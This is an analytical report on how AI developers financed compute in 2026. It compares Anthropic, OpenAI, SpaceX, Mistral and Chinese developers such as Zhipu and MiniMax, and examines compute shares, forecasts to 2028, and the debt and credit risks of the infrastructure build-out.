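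The leases may still help SpaceX catch up later, because the rent is customer revenue that it can spend as it likes. Once SpaceX delivers all the leased compute, Anthropic and Google would pay it about $48 billion a year. That is more than its AI business spent on equipment and buildings from 2023 to June 2026, and about two-thirds of the $70 billion analysts expected the whole company to invest in 2026. Before running costs, the rent would pay for roughly one new gigawatt of compute every year.

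If SpaceX kept those new gigawatts for Grok, the leader's customers would be paying for a follower's compute. SpaceX would also need much less from investors, although the analysts Gerut cited expected its annual capital spending to reach $197 billion by 2028 and its debt $350 billion by 2029. So far, however, it has rented much of its new capacity to Anthropic as well.

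## Mistral and the Chinese developers: followers with far less money

SpaceX had enough compute to rent some of it to Anthropic. The French developer Mistral and most Chinese developers have at most about 4% as much compute as Anthropic. Outside capital has not closed that gap, but the reason may not be a shortage of willing investors. A developer may have money but no legal way to buy the chips, or its business may need less compute.

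### Mistral's money

Mistral's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). In September, its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said it was on track for $1 billion by the end of the year (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). The table lists Mistral's main sources of outside capital since 2025.

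| Date | Source | Amount | Public investors or lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shares, in a round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML | €1.7 billion | Bpifrance, the French state investment bank |
| March 2026 | Loan from seven banks | $830 million | Bpifrance, La Banque Postale |
| September 2026 | Shares, in a round led by Samsung | €3 billion | Bpifrance, Luxembourg, the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund |

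The first row comes from Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) and the last mainly from Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. According to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, the loan pays for 13,800 Nvidia chips at a data centre near Paris and has limited recourse. This generally means that if Mistral stopped paying, the lenders could claim the chips and their earnings but little else the company owns.

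The new chips brought Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, that much compute would rent for $440 million to $660 million a year. Anthropic probably spent $31 billion to $36 billion on compute in 2026, so the rent on Mistral's 44 megawatts would be 1% to 2% of Anthropic's budget and about 1% of OpenAI's. Mistral has also rented from cloud companies, so its total may be higher, but even twice as much would be a small share of either company's budget.

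Under the parity condition, Mistral would have needed at least $30 billion of outside capital to match Anthropic in 2026 alone. The loan and the September round brought in about $4.3 billion. Investors valued Mistral at about $21 billion before that round, so raising $30 billion at that valuation would have given the new investors nearly 60% of the company.

Relative to revenue, investors were at least as generous to Mistral as to Anthropic, but Mistral had far less revenue. Its September round raised about $3.50 for each dollar of recurring revenue it expected by December, twice what Anthropic raised per dollar of revenue in November. Investors valued Mistral at about 24 times that expected revenue, compared with about 22 times revenue for Anthropic.

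France's small market for start-up funding may also have limited the size of the round. The French Tech Journal (2026) counted just over €8 billion of funding for all French start-ups in 2026 up to September, and Mistral's €3 billion was more than a third of it. But Mistral also raised money abroad, from Samsung, Nvidia and several American investment firms.

This is enough money for Mistral to keep its relative position but not to improve it. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts of compute by the end of 2027. If Anthropic's compute triples in 2027, as it roughly did in 2026, it will exceed 15 gigawatts, and Mistral will still have a little over 1% as much. Building 200 megawatts at $44 billion per gigawatt would cost about $8.8 billion, more than the roughly $6.3 billion in the table.

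Customers may cover some of the funding gap. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. If Microsoft uses this capacity itself, the deal will help pay for Mistral's data centres without giving Mistral more compute for its own models.

### Public money in Europe

Governments, unlike ordinary investors, may fund a follower to protect their country's access to AI. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, and Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that Europe needed an AI provider of its own. A government that fears losing access to American models may accept a poor return on its shares, so public money, like funding from a parent company, can keep coming when revenue is lower than expected.

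So far the amounts are small. Even if governments had supplied the whole September round, it would have paid for only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2026. Euronews (2026) puts Mistral's current spending on European data centres at €4 billion from all sources. That would build roughly 100 megawatts of capacity.

Mistral's main constraint is money. It can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia is one of its shareholders. Even with more money, it would still have to wait for data centres and bid against other buyers.

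### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

The Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.AI) and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan (about $105 million) and a net loss of $683 million in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). MiniMax's revenue that year was $79 million.

The table covers the first half of 2026 and draws on MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and Z.AI's announcement of the same title. The conversion into dollars uses Zhipu's own exchange rate.

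| First half of 2026, $ million | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Cost of sales | 105 | 96 |
| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
| Net loss | 308 | 358 |
| Cash and similar assets, end of June | 594 | 1,323 |
| Bank loans, end of June | 331 | 134 |

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax reports its compute costs separately. Research and development expenses include compute for training and experiments as well as researchers' pay, and cost of sales is mostly compute for serving customers. The sum of the two is therefore a rough upper limit on compute costs, at $422 million for Zhipu and $393 million for MiniMax.

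Anthropic spent about $9.6 billion on compute in the same six months, at least 11 times as much as the two combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much as both companies together in 2025.

MiniMax may also have paid for compute that it hasn't used yet. Its equipment, prepayments and other receivables grew by about $320 million during the half-year. Even if all of that went to compute, Anthropic spent more than eight times as much.

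Outside capital paid for most of what the two Chinese companies spent. Their revenue covered only about a third of the two cost lines, which exclude marketing and management. Anthropic was in much the same position in 2025, but it had $4.6 billion of revenue to show investors.

### A developer with money to spare

MiniMax's fundraising suggests that investors were not refusing to fund Chinese developers. In July 2026 it sold new shares for HK$9.5 billion (about $1.2 billion), or about $5.20 for each dollar of its annualised revenue. That ratio was close to OpenAI's in March and three times Anthropic's in November. Two days later MiniMax issued $830 million of convertible bonds that pay no interest.

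MiniMax lost $293 million in the first half, excluding stock-based pay and other special items. At that rate, its June cash and the proceeds of the July share sale would last more than four years, even if it had to repay the bonds when they fall due in 2027. With the July proceeds alone, MiniMax could have rented about 160 megawatts for a year at $12.5 million per megawatt. Yet it reported no significant capital commitments at the end of June.

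One explanation is that MiniMax couldn't find good compute to buy. It may also have been about to spend much more, since it raised the July money after the accounts closed. In August it asked shareholders to renew its mandate to issue shares (*Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*, 2026), which suggests it wanted the option to raise more. Even so, it had enough money in June for its existing plans. The accounts for the second half will show whether its spending on compute rose.

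Zhipu had less money to spare. Its cash would have covered only about a year of losses, and its bank loans had more than tripled since December. More outside capital would probably have helped, provided the company could find chips.

### Chips that money can't buy

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Dylan Patel estimated in August 2026 that less than 10% of the world's new AI compute, measured by power, was going to China. In 2022 China's share was 30% to 35%. He said China still relied largely on smuggled chips, memory from Samsung, and chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for companies it didn't know were working for Huawei.

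On these figures, the supply of new computing capacity limited what outside capital could have bought. Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, so China would add less than 3 gigawatts for all its AI developers, cloud companies and other users. Anthropic alone added about 3 gigawatts. A Chinese developer would have had to take nearly all of the country's new capacity to match Anthropic at home.

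If an investor had given Mistral and MiniMax $35 billion each, either could have paid for 2.8 gigawatts for a year, at $12.5 million per megawatt. Mistral could have bid for that capacity in a market adding 30 gigawatts, though its bid would have raised prices. MiniMax would have been bidding for nearly all of China's new supply. If investors had given every Chinese developer $35 billion, most of the money would have gone to the owners of chips and data centres, as in the earlier example with a fixed supply.

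Chinese developers can also rent compute abroad. Patel said many of the Nvidia chips Chinese companies buy end up in places such as Malaysia, and MiniMax spends much of its research budget on cloud services. With enough money, one of the smaller developers could probably find another hundred megawatts, but several gigawatts would be much harder. A foreign data centre that large would also attract American regulators' attention.

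Patel thinks finance also explains part of China's small share, because American investors are more willing to take large risks on start-ups. This effect is hard to separate from that of export controls. Investors have less reason to fund a Chinese data centre if it can't get the best chips, so the effect of the controls may be mistaken for caution among investors.

The Chinese government's largest contribution goes to chip makers. Patel says China subsidizes its semiconductor industry significantly more than all other countries combined subsidize theirs. He expects domestic factories to supply 5 to 10 gigawatts of AI chips in 2028, and thinks China could add 50 gigawatts from all sources in 2029. If most of that came from domestic chips, he says, it would be equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips. State money may eventually end the shortage, but it could not give Chinese developers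 parity with American ones in 2026.

Zhipu already serves customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips. The chips' limited memory made long inputs difficult, so Zhipu's engineers, with help from the company's own model, rewrote the software that runs on them and tripled its performance. Zhipu reports that in programming tasks, each unit of output now costs about as much as it does on mainstream imported chips.

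### ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek

Patel estimated that leading Chinese developers each have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of total compute, except ByteDance's AI unit, Seed, which has significantly more. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, so advertising can pay for Seed's chips.

ByteDance faces the same export controls as Zhipu but has more compute, which suggests that money still matters inside China. A rich parent company can outbid other buyers for scarce chips and rent more compute abroad. This funding moves compute towards ByteDance, but it can't do much to raise the national total and may even leave less for Zhipu and MiniMax.

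Alibaba is one of the backers of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Patel said that Moonshot had far less than a gigawatt. At the rents he gives, 100 to 200 megawatts would cost $1 billion to $3 billion a year, so even a small fraction of Anthropic's compute requires large sums from backers.

Patel's range may be too high for some developers. If Zhipu and MiniMax had each spent both of their cost lines entirely on compute, each could have rented about 50 to 85 megawatts in the first half of 2026. They may have added capacity since then, or they may be renting older and domestic chips for less than Patel's rates.

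### Compute that earns less

A developer might also buy less compute because its business doesn't need more. MiniMax and DeepSeek present themselves as cheaper alternatives to American systems, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. They and Mistral also publish models that customers can download. A bank that runs a Mistral model on its own servers pays for the compute itself.

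Low prices make additional compute less profitable. MiniMax earned $1.22 in revenue for each dollar of its cost of sales, and Zhipu's cloud business earned $1.33. OpenAI earned about $2.16 in 2025 for each dollar it owed Microsoft for serving customers. A Chinese developer would therefore gain much less than OpenAI from another megawatt at the same cost, even if customers used all the added capacity.

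But Zhipu apparently could have used more compute, at least to meet customer demand. Use of its cloud platform grew more than fortyfold between the start of 2026 and late August, while its average price roughly doubled. Zhipu attributes the higher prices to better models, but it also mentions a persistent global shortage of compute, and a company with plenty to spare would have had less reason to raise prices so sharply.

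Training a frontier model also takes only part of a leading developer's compute. Patel estimated that Anthropic did the initial training of Mythos, one of its most capable models, in about two months with less than 200 megawatts. A developer with 200 megawatts could in principle run training on that scale, but it would have nothing left for customers or experiments. Patel also estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI use about half of their compute for research and only about a tenth to develop the finished models.

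### How far behind the models are

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, even though Anthropic had at least 25 times as much compute as most of the Chinese developers that made them. A lead in compute doesn't produce an equally large lead in capability.

On some tests the Chinese models had already caught up. Zhipu's model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third on ExploitGym, behind those two. Successive Zhipu models rose from 32 to 60 in about 11 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models that autumn. Both also hold back some of their best work, so comparisons between public models probably understate their lead.

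Epoch AI considered how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It doubted that they could invent better algorithms faster, because testing new ideas takes compute and the richest developers probably employ the best researchers. Copying published methods helps, but the leaders can copy them too. The most promising shortcut is distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

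Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten. If it cut the requirement to a fifth, a 25-fold gap in compute would have the effect of a fivefold one. This would partly explain why the Chinese developers stay close to the leaders, but distillation mainly helps them catch up with models others have already built. The leaders could also limit distillation by keeping their best models to themselves or restricting who can use them.

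Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the lag had stayed roughly constant, though Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, had suggested that it might be widening. Epoch AI expects AI to do more of the research, and a developer with 5 gigawatts can run far more AI researchers than one with 200 megawatts. The capability gap could then grow even if the ratio between their compute stayed the same.

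## Compute shares and the limits of the capital market

Developers with 5 gigawatts are clearly far ahead of those with 200 megawatts. It is harder to say how the largest developers compare, or whether the one with the most revenue is pulling ahead, because none of them fully discloses which chips it uses and how many.

### Compute at the end of 2025

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five best-supplied developers rent or use, whoever owns it. The table shows their shares of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

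| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | about 11% | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | at least 1 million | at least 6% | An OpenAI memo and known chips at an Amazon site |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | about 4% | Its two sites in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit | about half of their parents' compute | about 15% together | A first guess |

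The compute estimate for OpenAI is the firmest. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. It converted these from the 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed, using the power needs of Nvidia's main chips and a guess at OpenAI's mix of them. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, faster than its power use, because newer chips do more computation per watt. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by plausible rental prices and reached a similar total. The estimate would be up to 30% lower if OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other overheads.

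Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relied partly on a memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's compute at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI was promoting its lead in compute to investors that spring, according to Quartz (2026), so it had a reason to guess low. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would mean about 0.8 gigawatts at equal prices. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year. Anthropic also uses many Amazon chips, which are relatively cheap, including about half a million H100-equivalents at one campus in Indiana.

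The world total is uncertain too. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI left out the last quarter's sales because new chips take time to install. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share rises from 11% to 14%. Allowing for this uncertainty, Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute, and all five developers together at probably less than half. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on other chips for their own customers, and counting those chips would add roughly a quarter to each developer's total.

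### Two developers pulling away together

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to finish 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts, and forecasters whom Epoch AI cited in May expected 5 to 6. Anthropic's accounts suggest it had less than that in the summer. It spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, apparently about half of it on expensive SpaceX capacity. At Patel's rents, this would pay for roughly 2 to 3 gigawatts. Anthropic would need to add capacity very quickly in the autumn to pass 5 gigawatts by the end of December, unless its Amazon and Google chips cost much less than average.

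OpenAI is therefore probably still ahead in gigawatts, but Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster. It has risen about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, compared with threefold a year at OpenAI, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

OpenAI and Anthropic are even closer in contracts for future compute. AIStockWire, a small newsletter, counts $730 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft is third with $71 billion and Meta fourth with $65 billion. The newsletter counts contracts at face value, including "up to" amounts that the buyer may never spend. It also leaves out the data centres that companies build for themselves, so it greatly understates Google's and Meta's future compute.

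On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are both pulling away from other developers. Their compute has grown faster than the world total, and neither has left the other behind. If compute had simply followed revenue, OpenAI would have pulled further ahead of Anthropic until the spring of 2026, after which Anthropic would have started to take the lead.

Google may belong in the same group, although Epoch AI knows too little about DeepMind's compute to measure its growth. Patel names only Meta and SpaceX as plausible candidates for third place, because both build compute before they have a customer for it.

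### How long two developers can outgrow the world

Epoch AI gives a simple example of where this could lead. Suppose the two developers have 20% of the world's compute, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third every year:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

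The threefold growth of the world total is close to the recent rate. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the world total will slow towards the same rate. Two developers that still grew fourfold a year would then double their share in about a year and a half.

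They may well fail to do this. Other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, so the two would have to buy them out or wait for new chips. And once the two had nearly all the world's compute, either could grow its compute faster than the world total only by taking chips from the other.

From then on, fourfold growth would depend on how fast the world could build AI infrastructure. Epoch AI calculates that spending on it would have to more than double every year, even though chips get cheaper. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

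### Patel's forecast for 2028

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 if the trend continues. The table uses his figures, starting from just under 4 gigawatts for the two companies combined at the beginning of 2026. The first row for 2028 keeps the share he expects by late 2027. The second uses a share of 75%, the middle of the range he mentions for the two to reach 100 gigawatts.

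| Year | New compute worldwide (GW) | Share going to the two | Their new compute (GW) | Their total at year's end (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 22.5 | 35 |
| 2028, at the late-2027 share | 70 | 50% | 35 | 70 |
| 2028, at a higher share | 70 | 75% | 52.5 | 88 |

The 30% in the first row may be too high. If each developer finishes 2026 with only slightly more than 5 gigawatts, the two will have taken about a fifth of the year's new compute.

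Patel agreed that the world would have over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The two developers would have about 35% of that power in one case and 44% in the other. Their share of compute would be higher because most of their chips would be new. Patel says the chips being installed now do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If every gigawatt installed from 2026 onwards does four times the work of an older one, their shares of compute would be 42% and 52%.

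The forecast therefore depends on the two getting about three-quarters of the new compute in 2028. If they got half of each year's new chips, they could reach a majority only by taking over older compute from other users, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

Rising rents could prevent that. Patel gives a range of rents for developers taking so much of the market, and even at the low end, $25 billion per gigawatt, the 52.5 gigawatts in the last row would cost $1.3 trillion a year. That is about 12 times the two developers' combined annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They could afford it only if revenue kept growing extremely fast.

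Owners of compute might also refuse to sell it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Patel doubts that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell as much as the two developers would want.

OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid other users for compute only while they sell better models. Patel pointed out that both had held back models in 2026 on safety grounds, which lets rivals catch up with the models customers can buy. Both have since released stronger models. But if governments imposed long delays on releases, revenue per gigawatt could stall, and the two companies could no longer pay much more than everyone else.

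Local opposition to data centres is the fourth obstacle. Patel mentioned a ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make builders pay their neighbours' property taxes. Such measures would slow the growth of the world's total compute, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce the two developers' share. Scarcer compute goes to the highest bidder, and a developer with sites already running would have an advantage over one still looking for land.

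### Who pays for the build-out

The whole build-out costs far more than AI developers take in. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $35 billion for 2026. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months and should reach about $55 billion for the year if its fourth-quarter revenue is $20 billion to $25 billion. China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth as much AI revenue as these two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

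| 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending worldwide | about 1,000 |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | about 770 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | about 90 |
| AI revenue of six Chinese companies | about 9 |
| Internal funds of OpenAI and Anthropic | 36 to 56 |

The hyperscaler figure, more than $1 trillion in 2027, is a projection from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The table leaves out Google's and Meta's AI sales, which are hard to separate from the rest of their business, and Mistral, which is too small to change the overall result.

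Revenue of about $100 billion is a tenth of the spending. After staff and other costs, the internal funds of the two largest developers equal 4% to 6% of the spending.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because data centres last for years. At the rates Epoch AI uses for servers and buildings, $1 trillion of new equipment costs its owners about $200 billion a year, which is still about four to six times the two developers' internal funds. In addition, around 70% of the new compute goes to users other than OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of it generates revenue by choosing advertisements on Instagram.

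Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for most of this out of profits from their other businesses. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the US Federal Reserve's observation that their strong cash flows had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. Patel says Google, Amazon and Meta now spend everything they bring in and also borrow, and that Microsoft will soon do the same. He projects $11 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, about $6 trillion of it from cash flow and $5 trillion from debt.

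He doesn't expect AI developers to pay for the build-out themselves soon. They might earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, but he estimates capital spending that year at about $2 trillion. Takeoff models in which a single economy pays for its own chips are closer to the present build-out than a model in which developers pay for chips out of their own sales.

### How much borrowing the market can bear

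The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together with chip makers and data-centre operators, they are borrowing more than the British government.

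Using a broader measure, the Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). It also found that seven large technology companies had over $3 trillion of obligations that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. These include leases that haven't started, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of chips' future value. This total is a maximum, and much of it will never become a loss.

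One follower's capital needs are modest compared with these sums. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which is about 7% of the debt the Federal Reserve counted. Epoch AI, which looked at Anthropic's expansion, also concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

But the outside capital a follower needs grows with the leader's budget. OpenAI needed $11 billion to $31 billion of it to match Anthropic's compute spending in 2026. If both companies' budgets tripled every year and their relative positions stayed the same, OpenAI would need roughly $100 billion to $280 billion in 2028. The top of that range is nearly as much as all the hyperscalers together are borrowing through bonds this year, and OpenAI would have to raise an even larger sum in 2029.

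The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The bank is concerned that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Outsiders also can't easily tell who would bear a loss. The bank put the hyperscalers' combined debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion and said that demand for capital on this scale may be pushing up interest rates around the world.

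The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that circular financing makes it hard to judge how much real demand there is for AI. It also notes that major central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation. Potential investors in a follower could therefore earn more than before on safe government bonds.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors grew more doubtful that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Later in November, the companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week. Prices had partly recovered by November 26, when the Bank of England reported, but another drop on December 4 left the index slightly below its level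 of a month earlier.

Not all of the swings reflected doubts about AI's earnings. Nvidia led them, and Lichtenberg reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the swings larger by cutting their borrowing, though it saw little damage to other markets.

The market stayed open to AI developers after the fall. Anthropic announced the final total of its $93.5 billion share sale at the end of the week in which the index lost $4 trillion. OpenAI's private round went much worse, so investors evidently still had money but had become more selective.

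Credit markets were similarly divided. The Bank of England reported that lower-rated borrowers linked to AI were having to pay more relative to safer ones, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's report, which covers the period to late October, the extra interest on American companies' bonds had barely changed for strong borrowers and had risen slightly for weak ones. These are early signs of caution rather than a credit squeeze, in which lenders cut back sharply and turn some borrowers away.

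### Who a credit squeeze would hurt

Among followers, those that burn the most cash would lose the most if outside capital shrank. Outside capital pays for 69% to 90% of OpenAI's compute in 2026, while customers pay for nearly all of Anthropic's. If both companies could spend only half as much outside money, OpenAI's compute budget would fall from between $50 billion and $65 billion to between $28 billion and $43 billion, while Anthropic's would stay at $31 billion to $36 billion. OpenAI would lose most or all of its lead in spending even if it kept all its customers. Savings would delay the cuts by about two years at OpenAI and about one year at Zhipu.

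A follower could also lose compute that it hasn't yet started to pay for. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders provide the riskier part of the loans for new data centres. When these investors become nervous, a landlord whose tenant has large losses and no credit rating may not get a loan. The site then never opens, even if the tenant could have afforded the rent.

Higher interest rates would hurt a developer much less than a refusal to lend. Patel suggests that Meta, which has recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, would willingly pay 8%. An extra 2.5 percentage points on the full $44 billion cost of a gigawatt is $1.1 billion a year, or about 9% of a typical annual rent. A developer whose models sell well can absorb that. A follower is in more danger if lenders turn it away while still lending to the leader, because the follower's compute then depends on its own revenue, as in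 the self-financing assumption.

The leader is also exposed through contracts it can't easily leave. AIStockWire marks $442 billion of Anthropic's compute contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can leave its main deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach, but not because demand has fallen. The newsletter marks no other buyer's contracts as non-cancelable, though that may only be because OpenAI hasn't published its terms.

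If a slump cut Anthropic's annualised revenue by a third, from $67.8 billion to about $45 billion, while its costs other than compute stayed at $29 billion, it would have $16 billion of internal funds to meet $69.8 billion of commitments due within the year. Its cash and unused credit of about $264 billion could cover that $53.8 billion shortfall for nearly five years. But the commitments grow as new sites open, and a company that has just lost a third of its sales can't count on investors to replace the money it uses up.

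A slump would also lower rents, which would help developers that had not already committed to a price. Suppose the leader has agreed to pay $12.5 billion per gigawatt and the market price then falls to $8 billion. The leader's $70 billion pays for 5.6 gigawatts, which a follower could rent at the new price for about $45 billion. OpenAI could take little advantage of lower rents because it has itself signed for more than $665 billion of chips and data centres. A developer with cash and few contracts would benefit most. MiniMax had plenty of cash and almost no contracts in June, but it can't legally buy the best chips.
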